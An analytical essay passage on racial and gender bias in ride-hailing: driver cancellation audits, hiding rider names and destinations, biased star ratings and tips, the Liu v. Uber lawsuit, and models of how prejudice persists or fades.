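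The Los Angeles audit avoids much of this problem because the students used their own names, which often gave no clear sign of race. But its Black and white riders were different people, so one student who stood in awkward places could affect a group's average. This is less of a concern because Brown found no consistent differences between students of the same race and gender. The Boston audit had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. In both cities, Uber drivers cancelled more often on Black riders.

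All the audits date from 2015 to 2017, and the apps have changed since then. Newer evidence comes from an experiment on Uber's app, which Knittel and colleagues reported in 2024. Drivers who saw the standard screen canceled more often when the rider's name was more common among African Americans. Drivers evidently still treated riders differently by name, even if the average delay was small.

An average delay of a few seconds is also a poor measure of how refusal affects a rider. At the Boston rate, a Black rider who takes 100 Uber rides would face about five extra cancellations because of their name. Over 20 rides, the chance of at least one such cancellation would be about two in three. The app hides much of this by finding another car, and the rider usually can't tell whether the driver cancelled out of prejudice or for another reason, such as a flat tyre. That may spare some riders the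 humiliation of watching taxis drive past, but it also leaves them with little evidence for a complaint when a driver has refused them because of their race.

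## Does hiding the rider's name or destination reduce refusals?

Drivers need the rider's name to find the right person at the kerb, so a platform can only delay showing it. Some drivers who would have declined the request because of the name will then cancel when they see it, while others may decide that cancelling isn't worth the trouble.

### Cancellations in Washington

After early reports of bias, several platforms began hiding riders' names and photos until a driver had accepted the request. Jorge Mejia and Chris Parker tested how well this worked on a large, unnamed platform in Washington, DC, in *When Transparency Fails* (2019). American University's *Ride Fair?* reports that they requested 3,200 rides from one Metro station to Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport over about six weeks in autumn 2018.

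Mejia and Parker requested rides through profiles of invented riders. Each profile had a photo, a rating of 4.8 and a name such as Keisha or Jamal for a Black rider, or Emily or Greg for a white one. Some photos had a rainbow filter to signal support for LGBT people. After a driver accepted, Mejia and Parker waited three minutes to see whether the driver would cancel. If not, they cancelled the ride themselves so that the driver received a fee. The drivers never met anyone, so a tester's behaviour could not affect the results, as it might have in the Seattle and Los Angeles studies.

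Mejia and Parker found no sign of bias in how drivers accepted requests. In a smaller version of the experiment a year earlier, every kind of rider waited about 25 seconds for a driver to accept, and the app quoted them all a pickup time of about six minutes. After accepting, however, drivers cancelled on about 3 per cent of white riders and 8 per cent of Black riders in 2018, Mejia said in INFORMS's *New Research Finds Racial Bias in Rideshare Platforms* (2020). The gap is about as large as Uber's in Boston, and the larger sample makes it more certain.

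*LGBTQ and Black Passengers Face more Rideshare Cancellations, Study Finds* (Aviles, 2019) reports that Black women and Black men were both nearly three times as likely as white riders to have a ride canceled. Prejudice against Muslims might have explained part of the larger gap for men in Boston, but it is a less likely explanation in this study. However, Mejia and Parker used only one photo for each combination of race and gender, so drivers may have reacted partly to particular faces.

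American University reports that the rainbow filter made a cancellation about 1.5 times as likely, while Aviles reports that it nearly doubled the chance. Black riders with the filter faced no extra penalty for the combination.

The Washington experiment does not establish Parker's claim that hiding names only pushes the problem to a later stage, because it took place entirely after the platform had changed the request screen. Suppose that prejudiced drivers now cancel on 5 per cent of Black riders' requests. The results would fit an earlier decline rate of 15 per cent, in which case hiding names would have prevented two-thirds of these refusals, or one of 5 per cent, in which case it would have prevented none.

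A cancellation also delays a rider more than an early refusal. In a post on an LSE blog, Mejia and Parker suggest that riders may be better off if biased drivers turn them down immediately. Drivers who cancelled in the 2017 experiment typically did so after nearly two minutes, whereas declining a request takes about ten seconds. With those figures, hiding names saves riders time only if it prevents more than about nine in ten refusals. But riders can see and complain about a cancellation, which they can't do with an early refusal.

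### What higher fares changed

Mejia and Parker made two opposing predictions about busy hours, when fares rise. A higher fare might persuade a prejudiced driver to take a rider he would otherwise refuse, or drivers might become choosier because they know another rider will come along soon.

In 2018, the racial gap shrank at busy times, but the gap for riders with the rainbow filter did not. Mejia and Parker's *Online Appendix for "When Transparency Fails"* gives counts from the 2017 experiment, which had about 1,600 requests. These counts show that such comparisons are based on few cancellations.

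| Riders | Cancellations, quiet hours | Cancellations, busy hours |
|---|---|---|
| White | 13 of 395 (3.3%) | 12 of 393 (3.1%) |
| Black | 32 of 388 (8.2%) | 18 of 391 (4.6%) |
| No rainbow filter | 21 of 389 (5.4%) | 15 of 397 (3.8%) |
| Rainbow filter | 24 of 394 (6.1%) | 15 of 387 (3.9%) |

The racial gap was 5 percentage points in quiet hours, which is unlikely to be due to chance. It was only 1.5 points in busy hours, but a difference that large between quiet and busy hours would appear by chance about one time in nine.

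The 2017 evidence on the rainbow filter is much weaker than Mejia and Parker suggest. They report a highly significant effect in quiet hours that disappeared in busy ones. But the effect consists of three extra cancellations in nearly 400 requests, and chance would produce a difference at least that large about two times in three. They also made all the requests with the filter after all those without it, so anything else that changed in between could have affected the comparison. The 2018 experiment fixed this problem and provides better evidence.

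The smaller racial gap at busy times doesn't show why drivers discriminate. Extra money can make up for a driver's dislike of a rider, as in Becker's theory, or for a low tip the driver expects. The drivers working at rush hour may also differ from those working at other times, and ethics rules prevented Mejia and Parker from recording anything about the drivers.

Dislike more naturally explains the refusals of riders with the rainbow filter, since it is hard to see what a driver could infer from the filter about tips or safety. If so, the dislike was apparently strong enough to outweigh a rush-hour fare.

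### A bigger rating on Uber's screen

Knittel and colleagues tested more directly whether it matters what drivers see and when. With Uber's help, they changed the screen for drivers on real trips in Boston, Los Angeles and Seattle from September to November 2018. They randomly assigned 3,600 drivers in each city to three equal groups. The first group kept the standard screen, which showed the rider's rating before the driver accepted and the name afterwards. The second saw the same rating in larger type and a different colour. The third saw the rider's name from the start.

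The trial covered 10,800 drivers, with 100 to 1,000 trips each. Knittel and colleagues used real riders and their own names, and compared cancellations by how common each rider's name was among African Americans.

In the abstract of *Using Information to Curb Racial Discrimination*, Knittel and colleagues write that the larger rating "eliminates" the racial gap in cancellations found with the standard screen. They found little evidence that showing the name earlier changed the cancellation rate.

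The abstract gives no effect sizes or margins of error, so "eliminates" could mean that the gap was close to zero or only that it was too small to detect. Two of the researchers worked for Uber, and the data are not public. The researchers registered the trial in 2024, six years after it ended, so the registration is not evidence that they chose these comparisons in advance. Still, this is the best available test of the screen itself because it randomly assigned so many drivers.

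### Prejudice or missing information?

The rating was already on the screen, so the larger type gave drivers no new information. If they had cancelled because they disliked Black riders, enlarging the rating should have made little difference. The result therefore suggests statistical discrimination, in which drivers overlooked the rating and used the name to guess what kind of passenger they would get.

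Such guesses can be based on very little evidence. Hanrahan and colleagues quote a driver who blamed racial tension when his rating fell after he drove passengers from the Black Entertainment Television awards. Other drivers in the same discussion replied that they had had good experiences with Black passengers.

Alternatively, the larger rating may have led drivers to decline some requests that they would otherwise have accepted and then cancelled. If Black riders had lower ratings on average, drivers who paid more attention to ratings might have declined more of their requests. The racial gap in cancellations would then shrink even if Black riders found it no easier to get a car. Ge and colleagues found that drivers gave their Black and white testers similar ratings, which makes this less likely. Comparing acceptances as well as cancellations would test this explanation, and the trial recorded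 both.

More information about guests has had a similar effect on Airbnb. Marginal Revolution's *Reducing Discrimination with More Information* (2019) describes an experiment in which Cui, Li and Zhang sent requests from invented guests to 1,801 Airbnb hosts. Hosts accepted guests with Black-sounding names 19.2 percentage points less often than guests with white-sounding names. When each guest had one positive review, the difference was no longer detectable. Hiding guests' photos did much less to narrow Airbnb's racial gap.

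*Fighting discrimination with reputation* reports that minority drivers with five or fewer reviews on a ridesharing platform earned 11.6 per cent less revenue than similar majority drivers. Among experienced drivers, the gap was 3.3 per cent. The researchers used a surge in demand, which brought some drivers extra reviews, to check that the reviews themselves helped. Passengers were judging drivers in that study, but the lesson is similar for Uber drivers judging riders. A rating can protect people from guesses about their group only once they have one, so showing ratings in larger type would help new riders least.

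The Washington experiment is consistent with this. Black riders in the experiment faced more cancellations even though all riders had the same good rating, but so did real Black riders on Uber's standard screen, where the rating was visible but small.

The results for the third group in Uber's trial are harder to explain by displacement. If Lyft's earlier display of names explained the lack of a gap there in Boston, as Ge and colleagues thought, the same change should have reduced the gap on Uber. But Knittel and colleagues found that changing when the name appeared within a single app made little difference. Perhaps drivers who have only seconds to respond look at the distance and the fare and don't read the name. Lyft and Uber may also have differed in Boston for reasons other than when they showed the name, such as which drivers used each app.

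### An address as a clue to race

Hiding the name does not help much if drivers can guess a rider's race from where the rider is going. *Ride Acceptance Behaviour of Ride-sourcing Drivers* (2021) reports that platforms have hidden destinations from drivers partly to prevent this kind of discrimination, though doing so can reduce drivers' earnings. Drivers also try to guess a hidden destination from other clues. *Effect of trip attributes on ridehailing driver trip request acceptance* (2024) summarises an interview finding that this guesswork may affect whether they accept a request, as may the pickup point, surge pricing and the passenger's rating.

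In a segregated city, refusing riders by address can have much the same effect as refusing them by name. Suppose 80 per cent of group B live in the south, 80 per cent of group A live in the north, and everyone is going home. If drivers decline one in ten trips to the south and none to the north, they turn down 8 per cent of group B's requests and 2 per cent of group A's. That 6-point gap is slightly larger than the one for names in Boston. It appears even if drivers have no racial prejudice and avoid the south only because they rarely find a passenger for the trip back.

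### California shows drivers the destination

In December 2019, Uber began showing California drivers the destination, distance and estimated fare before they accepted a trip, and all of them had these details by mid-January 2020. It also stopped counting refusals against a driver's status in its rewards scheme. Uber made these changes to try to avoid treating its drivers as employees under a new state law, AB5, because drivers who could pick their trips looked more like independent contractors. It reminded drivers that avoiding neighbourhoods was still against its rules and also broke California law.

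Anne Brown, who ran the Los Angeles audit, expected more discrimination. She told Said of the San Francisco Chronicle that taxi drivers could already ask where passengers were going and served low-income and minority neighbourhoods badly. She also worried that if drivers refused to take people into a district, fewer cars would be there when someone wanted to leave, and residents would wait longer even for drivers who were happy to carry them.

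Uber introduced the change gradually, so it could compare drivers who saw destinations with drivers who did not. It looked at trips to Bay Area districts that a regional transport agency had classed as disadvantaged, and told Said it had found no difference between the two groups in acceptance rates or arrival times. This is the most relevant evidence on destinations, and it counts against Brown's prediction. But Uber gave no figures, and the comparison covered only the first few weeks, when drivers had just received a warning against avoiding neighbourhoods. An average across many districts could also hide a few that drivers avoided.

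Drivers became choosier over the following year. In spring 2021, Uber said that too many were accepting only lucrative rides, according to the Chronicle report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Uber May Stop Letting Drivers See Destinations and Name Prices in California*. By then, California voters had passed Proposition 22, which let Uber keep treating drivers as contractors. On 18 May, Uber began showing trip details only to drivers who had accepted at least five of their last ten requests. The company had tested this rule after pickup times in California rose by 56 per cent, and reported that it helped.

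Showing drivers the destination cannot explain all of the rise in pickup times. Hiltzik (2021), in *Uber reneges on the 'flexibility' it gave drivers to win their support*, points out that Uber had also let drivers set higher fares, which many riders refused to pay, and that too few drivers had returned to work as the pandemic eased. The figure also covers the whole state, so it doesn't show whether riders in Black or Hispanic neighbourhoods were affected more than others.

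Uber's new rule limited how many trips a driver could refuse, whatever the reason. If one request in five is for a trip to a certain district, a driver can refuse them all, accept every other request, and still have an acceptance rate of 80 per cent. The rule might encourage this, since a driver who has to accept half of all requests has a reason to save refusals for the trips he dislikes most.

### Records with too many holes

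Gaps and apparent errors in Lyft's data limit what California's public records can show about each neighbourhood. Ride-hailing companies must report trip requests and completed trips to the state's Public Utilities Commission. The first reports it made public cover September 2019 to August 2020, which includes the time when drivers began to see destinations. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) found that Lyft had supplied only 36 per cent of the required data in usable form. Lyft also appeared to have accepted every request across large parts of the state, which is implausible, and its two totals for completed trips differed by 49.7 million, or 81 per cent.

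According to a presentation by SFCTA (2023), Lyft's data could not be used to analyse acceptance rates. Uber's data were more complete, but its two totals differed by 9.3 million trips. Lyft was not yet showing drivers destinations when Uber began to, so consistent records from both companies would have allowed a comparison between drivers who saw destinations and drivers who did not, in the same neighbourhoods and months.

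That opportunity has become rarer, because Uber and Lyft now show drivers the destination in advance across much of the United States. Brown's Los Angeles data are from 2016 and 2017, before drivers there could see destinations in advance. In a new test, testers could request rides from the same pickup point to different neighbourhoods, with the same rider name and a similar fare. They would need to measure how long drivers take to accept, because the app passes a declined request to the next driver without telling the rider.

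## Do ratings and tips carry the bias that a refusal would have carried?

Hanrahan and colleagues expected riders who could not avoid a driver to leave a lower rating instead. Several researchers have tested, mostly outside ride-hailing, whether customers give some workers lower ratings or smaller tips for the same service. It is harder to test whether the lack of choice causes customers to do this.

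### How riders' prejudice can cost a driver the job

Rosenblat and colleagues argue that drivers can lose their jobs because prejudiced riders rate them poorly, without anyone at Uber considering race. They assume that Uber does not intend this, but the effect on the driver is the same as if it did.

Uber can stop giving work to drivers whose average rating is too low, whereas ratings of eBay sellers and Airbnb hosts mainly inform other users. Many riders don't know this and think four stars out of five is a good score, although an average of four is far below Uber's cut-off. A rider with a mild preference for drivers like herself could therefore give other drivers four stars, believing she was being kind, and do them real harm.

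In 2016, the evidence that star ratings might be biased came from other settings. For example, online adverts for an iPod drew fewer and lower offers when the photo showed it in a Black person's hand. This makes bias in ratings plausible but doesn't measure it.

Uber has accepted that riders sometimes punish drivers for things the drivers don't control. It told drivers in some cities that it would ignore ratings from trips with high surge pricing, because riders were giving drivers lower ratings over the price. Uber could do this because it knows which trips had surge pricing, but it has no such record of which riders are prejudiced, so it can't exclude their ratings in the same way.

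Drivers also can't tell whether bias has lowered their ratings. Hanrahan and colleagues quote a young Black driver whose average rating was 4.64 on his fourth day, and who asked other Black drivers whether they were always close to deactivation too. If he had 25 ratings by then, two one-star ratings from angry riders and one four-star rating would be enough to explain his average, even if the other 22 riders all gave him five stars.

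### Women lose more stars when a ride goes wrong

Greenwood, Adjerid and Angst used imaginary rides to study ratings in *How Unbecoming of You* (2019). A field experiment would have meant giving real riders bad rides on purpose. They recruited 919 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and told them that a new company called Agile Rides wanted their opinion. Each participant saw one driver's profile, with a photo of a Black or white man or woman, pictures of the car, and good or mediocre reviews. The participant rated the driver out of seven stars, read a description of a good or bad ride with that driver, and rated the driver again.

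The driver's gender made no clear difference to the first rating, or to the second rating after a good ride. But a bad ride lowered men's ratings by about 2.6 stars and women's by about 3.0. Women received the extra penalty when the car was dirty, the driving was poor or the driver took a bad route, but not when the pickup was slow or the driver didn't help with luggage. Greenwood and colleagues had expected this pattern, because people tend to see cleaning as women's work and street knowledge as men's.

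White male raters seem to account for most of the gap. Their extra penalty for women was about 0.7 stars, or nearly 1.2 stars when the woman had good earlier reviews. The second figure is shaky because it comes from small groups. If race and gender were unrelated among the participants, about 390 of them were white men. Half of those men saw a driver with good reviews, which is around 24 men for each combination of driver and ride.

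Still, the result suggests a limit to how much a good reputation helps. Although a single positive review helped Black guests get accepted on Airbnb, good reviews did not protect women here once something had gone wrong. The journal version of *How Unbecoming of You* (2020) reports the same pattern.

The effect on a woman's average rating could be small, because most rides go well. The main estimate of the extra penalty is 0.42 of a star out of seven, or about 0.28 on a five-star scale. If one ride in 20 goes badly, that penalty lowers her average by 0.014 of a star. People who only read about a bad ride may also react differently from people who experienced one, though the direction of the difference is hard to guess.

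Participants in Greenwood and colleagues' experiment could not pick another driver. The experiment did not compare them with people who could, so its results can't show whether the lack of choice made the ratings harsher.

### Smaller tips for Black taxi drivers

A study of taxi tips in New Haven, Connecticut, comes closer to a test with real money. Drivers there got most of their passengers from a dispatcher or a taxi-stand queue, which paired them more or less at random, much as an app does. For *To Insure Prejudice*, Ayres, Vars and Zakariya (2005) paid 12 drivers a dollar for each survey they filled in after a ride, and collected 1,066 surveys in April and May 2001.

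The table shows the average tip as a percentage of the fare, and how often passengers left nothing.

| Passengers | Tip, white drivers | Tip, Black drivers | No tip, white drivers | No tip, Black drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 26.7% | 17.9% | 6.3% | 12.2% |
| Black | 11.0% | 7.4% | 33.0% | 43.2% |
| Hispanic | 17.5% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 42.9% |
| Asian | 16.1% | 18.1% | 9.5% | 13.9% |
| All | 20.3% | 12.6% | 15.7% | 28.3% |

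Ayres and colleagues estimated that Black drivers' tips were 9.1 percentage points lower than white drivers', after adjusting for the time, place and other features of the ride. Black passengers also tipped Black drivers less, which looks more like a shared prejudice than a preference for one's own group. Asian passengers were an exception, but their figures come from only 78 rides.

Some passengers may have tipped Black drivers less without noticing. Passengers rounded the tip up to the next dollar on 32 per cent of rides with white drivers and 24 per cent of rides with Black drivers. Ayres and colleagues attribute about a third of the gap in tips to rounding, and about a quarter to passengers who left no tip.

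The main weakness is that only four drivers were white and six were Black, so one or two unusually charming white drivers could have widened the gap in tips. The statistical model allows for differences between individual drivers, but four people are too few to represent white taxi drivers in general. The drivers also reported their own tips, with no receipts to check them against.

White drivers received $1.54 per ride in tips and Black drivers $1.02, on an average fare of $9.26. If the gap is real, it cost Black drivers about 5 per cent of a white driver's fare and tip combined, the equivalent of losing one ride in 20. Black drivers would have lost more if passengers had been free to choose and more than one in 20 had avoided them, unless other passengers had taken their place.

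Almost all the New Haven passengers paid in cash, so they had to tip, or not, in front of the driver. An app removes that awkwardness, which might make it easier to leave a Black driver nothing, but might also make people tip all drivers less.

Tips can also lead to refusals. Black passengers in New Haven tipped 9.2 per cent of the fare on average, compared with 21.6 per cent for white passengers. Ayres and colleagues calculated that a driver who judged passengers only by what he could see at the kerb would expect about 9 per cent less revenue from a Black passenger. Poverty may explain much of this difference, but the surveys did not record income. Whatever the cause, the difference gives drivers a motive for statistical discrimination. Ayres and colleagues proposed including the tip in the fare, which would deal with both problems.

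### Replacing five stars with a thumb

The largest study of race and customer ratings uses data from a home-services platform in the United States and Canada. Sora Jun, Tristan Botelho and colleagues published it in *Nature* in 2025. They analysed 100,759 completed jobs and nearly 70,000 ratings, according to Rice Business' *Thumbs Up*, a summary from Jun's university.

Under a five-star system, white workers averaged 4.79 stars and non-white workers 4.72. White workers were also 3.5 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to get five stars (the summary gives both figures). The platform used ratings to calculate pay, and non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned.

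The platform then switched to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating without telling customers in advance, and the racial gaps in ratings and income disappeared. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*, a post about the study, suggests that a slightly biased customer can take one star off a good job and still feel generous, but will rate the same job as good when the only options are good and bad.

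Something else could have changed on the platform at the same time, but online experiments support this explanation. Participants who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality gave non-white workers lower scores on the five-star scale, but the gap was smaller when they rated with a thumbs up or down. Telling people who used five stars to consider only whether the work was good or bad also reduced the gap.

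Under the new system, 95.9 per cent of white workers' ratings and 95.4 per cent of non-white workers' ratings were positive. That half-point difference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, non-white workers were still about 12 per cent more likely to get a thumbs-down, and a company that removed workers for bad ratings would count those thumbs-downs.

Greenwood and colleagues' results suggest that replacing stars with thumbs-up or thumbs-down may not remove gender bias. In their experiment, women drivers lost more stars than men only after a bad ride, when a rider would choose thumbs-down anyway. The simpler scale should help most with customers who slightly underrate good work, and less with riders who forgive a man's wrong turn but not a woman's. The home-services study covered only male workers, so it can't show whether the simpler scale reduces bias against women.

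### From 0.07 of a star to a lost account

None of these studies measures whether Uber or Lyft riders give lower ratings to drivers of one race. The closest evidence from shared rides comes from BlaBlaCar, where passengers rated drivers from their own group 0.03 to 0.04 of a star higher than other drivers.

Gaps this size would not change the fare on Uber, but they could matter a good deal for drivers near the cut-off. Suppose that drivers' averages form a bell curve around 4.8, with 2.5 per cent of drivers below 4.6, roughly as Uber's figures for 2014 suggest. If riders rate one group 0.07 lower for the same driving, about 10 per cent of that group falls below 4.6, four times the original share, although the two groups' averages would look almost identical on a rider's screen. Real ratings probably have a longer tail of low scores, which would make the increase smaller.

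The 0.014-star penalty for women would have a much smaller effect, raising the share below the cut-off from 2.5 per cent to between 3 and 4 per cent.

A racial gap like the one in home services would be a serious injustice to the drivers who lost their accounts, but the group as a whole might still do better under automatic assignment than if riders could choose. In the example, about eight more drivers in every 100 lose their accounts because of biased ratings. The group would lose as much if riders could choose and each of its drivers lost 8 per cent of their work. Avoidance by riders could reduce their work by more than that, judging by the empty seats in minority men's cars on BlaBlaCar, although the men's higher prices may explain some of the empty seats.

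This comparison treats 100 drivers who each lose 8 per cent of their income as equal to eight drivers who lose all of it. Many people would consider the second outcome worse, especially if those eight have car loans to pay.

### Pay gaps among drivers

If riders' bias costs drivers money, it might show up in their pay. In *Evaluating Fairness in Black-box Algorithmic Markets*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) looked for pay gaps in a 2021 survey of drivers in Chicago. Asian drivers reported the lowest hourly pay, typically $12 to $13. Pay was more strongly related to race than to health insurance, hours or time on the platform.

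The survey can't show why. Of 7,021 responses, fewer than half included usable answers to most of the questions Liu and colleagues needed, and drivers may not have calculated their hourly pay the same way. Liu and colleagues mention biased ratings as one possible cause, but the data contain no ratings, and drivers who wait in districts with few requests would earn less even if every rider gave them five stars.

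The same caution applies to gender. Liu and colleagues cite Cook and others (2021), who found a significant pay gap between men and women driving for Uber. Uber's software sets pay and riders do not, so the gap is not in itself a sign of biased riders. It could also come from where people drive and how long they have been driving.

### Liu v. Uber

Thomas Liu, an Asian-American man from Hawaii, drove for Uber in San Diego until October 2015, when the company removed him because his average rating had fallen below 4.6. He said that passengers had cancelled after seeing his photo and had asked in an unfriendly way where he was from. In October 2020 he sued Uber on behalf of non-white drivers across the country (Eidelson, 2020, *Uber sued by non-white drivers alleging race-biased ratings lead to firings*). Uber called the suit "flimsy" and said that ride-hailing had greatly reduced bias for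 both drivers and riders.

Liu relied on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination in employment. Under it, a worker can claim disparate treatment by showing that the employer meant to discriminate, or disparate impact by showing that a practice harms one group more than others, whatever the employer intended. In a disparate impact case, the employer can defend the practice as related to the job and necessary for the business, and the worker can answer that a less harmful practice would serve just as well.

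Four years before the suit, Rosenblat and colleagues predicted that a disparate-impact claim against Uber would probably fail for one of three reasons. Title VII protects employees, and Uber treats its drivers as contractors. Uber could argue that it has no other practical way to supervise so many drivers. And to prove that ratings harm minorities, a driver would need data that only Uber has.

Liu's case failed on the data, because the district judge, Vince Chhabria, saw no sign that Uber actually removed more minority drivers for low ratings. He dismissed four versions of the complaint and called the first "sparse and poorly drafted", according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Wins Dismissal of Star-Rating Racial Bias Claims, For Now* (2021). But he found the overall theory "certainly plausible", according to the *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2023), which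 the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces Title VII, filed in support of Liu's appeal.

Liu's lawyer tried to show a racial disparity with a survey of Uber drivers. It went to 20,000 drivers and 4,093 answered, though Bloomberg Law's *Uber Again Wins Race Bias Class Action Dismissal in California* (2022) describes it as a survey of 20,000. Among respondents, 17.4 per cent of white drivers, 24.1 per cent of Black drivers and 24.6 per cent of Asian drivers said that Uber had removed them because of their ratings. An economist put the odds of such a result at 1 in 10,000 if race had played no part.

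The question was flawed because it asked only drivers whom Uber had deactivated whether low ratings were the reason. Chhabria gave an example with 100 white and 100 Black drivers, in which Uber removes 20 white drivers and ten Black drivers, including five from each group for low ratings. Half of the removed Black drivers would then blame their ratings, compared with a quarter of the removed white drivers, even though ratings led to the same number of removals in each group.

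Many drivers misread the question. When the lawyer wrote again to those who had answered no, just over half of the people who replied had never lost their accounts. This partly corrects the mistake, because drivers who still had their accounts belong in the comparison. But nobody knew how many others had skipped the question, or whether white drivers had skipped it more often.

The sample is a bigger problem, because everyone who received the survey was a client of a lawyer who was suing Uber. Even among the white respondents, about one in six said they had lost their account because of their ratings, many times the share of Uber drivers with averages below 4.6 in 2014. These figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the gap suggests that drivers with a grievance were much more likely to answer. The survey is little more than a reason to look at Uber's own records.

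In *Thomas Liu v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (2024), three Ninth Circuit judges upheld the dismissal of Liu's lawsuit and rejected his claim that Uber had meant to discriminate. Liu argued that Uber must have known ratings could be biased, since it had once refused to allow tips in its app because riders' bias might affect them. The judges answered that knowing about a harmful effect is different from intending it.

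The judges also objected that riders who cancelled when they saw Liu's photo never rated him, so they could not have lowered his average. Some of the riders most prejudiced against a driver may therefore be missing from his ratings.

The EEOC thought the courts had asked for too much too early. It cited a case about a mobile-home park in Virginia that required every occupant to prove legal status. The tenants only had to show that 36.4 per cent of Latino residents in the state were undocumented, compared with 3.6 per cent of other residents, not how many Latino families had lost their homes. On this view, research on biased ratings should have been enough for Liu to get past the first stage and demand Uber's data. The appeal judges accepted that outside research might be enough in some cases, but found that Liu's sources contained too little about conditions at Uber. In July 2024, the EEOC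 (2024) criticised that ruling as well.

Drivers need evidence of a racial gap to start a case, but they can't get that evidence without starting one. The home-services study appeared after the ruling and would strengthen a new complaint, but a judge could still object that it concerns a different company. The Ninth Circuit's decision sets no precedent, and the court did not decide whether drivers are employees or whether riders' ratings are biased.

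State rules may help some drivers where Title VII does not. Rosenblat and colleagues noted that some state laws, such as Minnesota's, might protect contractors from discrimination. According to Eidelson, California's Proposition 22 banned discrimination against drivers and required companies to let them appeal deactivations. On appeal, however, a driver would find it much harder to dispute an average of 500 anonymous ratings than a particular accusation.

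### Looking for bias in the ratings

Uber could look for a racial gap itself. Rosenblat and colleagues proposed that platforms compare ratings, warnings and deactivations across groups of drivers, and perhaps publish the results. They also suggested giving less weight to ratings from riders who rate some groups lower. Hanrahan and colleagues suggested the same a year later.

A company would find it difficult to detect bias in one rider's ratings. A rider who takes 50 trips a year, a fifth of them with minority drivers, gives those drivers only ten ratings, far too few to reveal a gap of 0.07 of a star. The same gap would be clear over millions of trips. A company could therefore learn that its ratings are biased without knowing which riders' ratings to discount. It could raise the averages of the affected drivers instead, but it would first have to decide how much of the gap is due to prejudice.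 Some riders may give fewer stars because they and the driver shared no language, for instance, and people disagree about whether that is a fair reason.

Another proposal is to make riders explain a low rating. Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, added a similar requirement after complaints that its users reported people as suspicious because of their race. Anyone who mentioned race then had to give at least two other details, such as hairstyle or clothing. Uber could check some explanations against data from the driver's phone, which shows speeding, hard braking and the route. That might protect a woman whom a rider wrongly accuses of bad driving, but not one wrongly accused of having a dirty car. It would also mean that Uber monitored every driver more closely to catch a few unfair riders.

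## Does pairing strangers deepen prejudice over time or reduce it?

A driver who suspects that prejudice lowered his rating may start refusing riders from the group he blames. Those riders may then think worse of drivers, and prejudice on both sides could grow over repeated refusals. Automatic assignment might instead reduce prejudice, because it puts people in a car with someone they would otherwise have avoided. Most audits and rating studies cover single rides, so they can't show whether prejudice grows or shrinks over several years.

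### Drivers who answer bias with bias

Hanrahan and colleagues studied UberPeople, a forum that drivers run for other drivers. They collected threads posted between January 2015 and February 2017, mostly in the Complaints section. They expected drivers to complain about prejudiced riders, but were surprised by how openly drivers described their own prejudices, often as a response to riders' prejudices.

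Uber doesn't tell drivers who gave them a low rating, so drivers who retaliate do so against other riders. One driver wrote that whenever his average fell by 0.01, he gave every rider that day a poor rating. Another had decided that some areas were hopeless and now gave more than four stars only to riders who amused him. A driver whose rating fell after the Black Entertainment Television awards said he would cancel whenever he saw a group of Black men. Another complained that Indian riders took short trips, didn't tip and gave low ratings.

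A Black driver on the forum also suspected that Uber deliberately sent Black drivers to Black neighbourhoods. Others doubted it, but forum members often advised being choosier about neighbourhoods. If drivers follow that advice, people in the neighbourhoods they avoid wait longer, whether or not the suspicion was right.

The threads can't show how common any of this is. Hanrahan and colleagues chose threads that discussed bias and covered a range of practices, and people who post in a complaints section are probably angrier than most drivers. Some drivers may never have carried out their threats. A driver may also have disliked a group long before his rating fell. Other drivers on the forum advised ignoring bad ratings, saying that ratings from decent passengers would soon outweigh them.

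How common retaliation is determines whether bias can feed on itself. Suppose each biased act provokes r further biased acts on average. Counting all the later rounds, one act becomes

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r).

If one biased act in ten provokes another, retaliation adds only about 11 per cent to the total; if one in two does, the total doubles. Bias grows without limit only if r, the average number of further acts each act directly provokes, reaches 1. We can't estimate r from the forum.

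Fear of losing the job may limit retaliation by drivers who experience racism. For *A Report on the Experience of Racism for Uber Riders and Drivers*, Piracha, Connelly and colleagues (2025) held small focus groups with 20 Uber drivers in Melbourne, all men from African, Asian or Middle Eastern backgrounds. Seventeen had experienced racism while driving. Many felt they had to put up with abuse because they could lose their account over a low rating or a complaint. Some avoided certain suburbs or stopped driving at night because they felt unsafe, which leaves riders there with fewer cars even if the drivers don't want to retaliate.

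Piracha and colleagues also sent 15 testers on 450 rides. The cancellation rate was 17.7 per cent for white testers, 14 per cent for East Asian testers and 8.7 per cent for African testers. About 87 per cent of the drivers were not white, so the pattern could mean that drivers had learned to avoid white riders. It could also reflect where the testers lived, because they mostly rode from their own homes, and Piracha and colleagues suggest that demand was higher in the wealthier areas where the white testers lived.

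### How reviews wear down a first impression

In *Discrimination in Online Markets* (2019), Monachou and Ashlagi modelled a platform that pairs employers and workers at random and lets the employer refuse. This is close to ride-hailing if the employer is a rider and the worker is a driver. In the model, majority and minority drivers are equally good, but some riders wrongly expect minority drivers to be worse.

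A rider judges a driver by combining this first impression with the driver's reviews. Her estimate of the chance that the driver is good is

(G + G₀) / (G + B + N₀),

where G and B are the driver's good and bad reviews. Her first impression counts as N₀ imaginary reviews, G₀ of them good. Suppose it counts as ten reviews. An unbiased rider imagines eight good ones and a biased rider only four, so a new minority driver gets an estimate of 80 per cent from one and 40 per cent from the other. After ten real reviews, eight of them good, the biased rider's estimate rises to 60 per cent. After 90 reviews, 72 of them good, it is 76 per cent, and the unbiased rider still says 80.

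Even so, minority drivers earn less over their careers in the model, because they lose work to early refusals and later fair treatment doesn't make up for it. If riders are picky enough, some drivers never get enough rides to prove themselves.

The model assumes that biased riders review their rides honestly, so it leaves out the prejudiced reviews that worried Hanrahan and colleagues. Experience protects individual drivers in the model, but riders never change their minds about the group, however many good drivers they meet, and each new minority driver starts again at 40 per cent.

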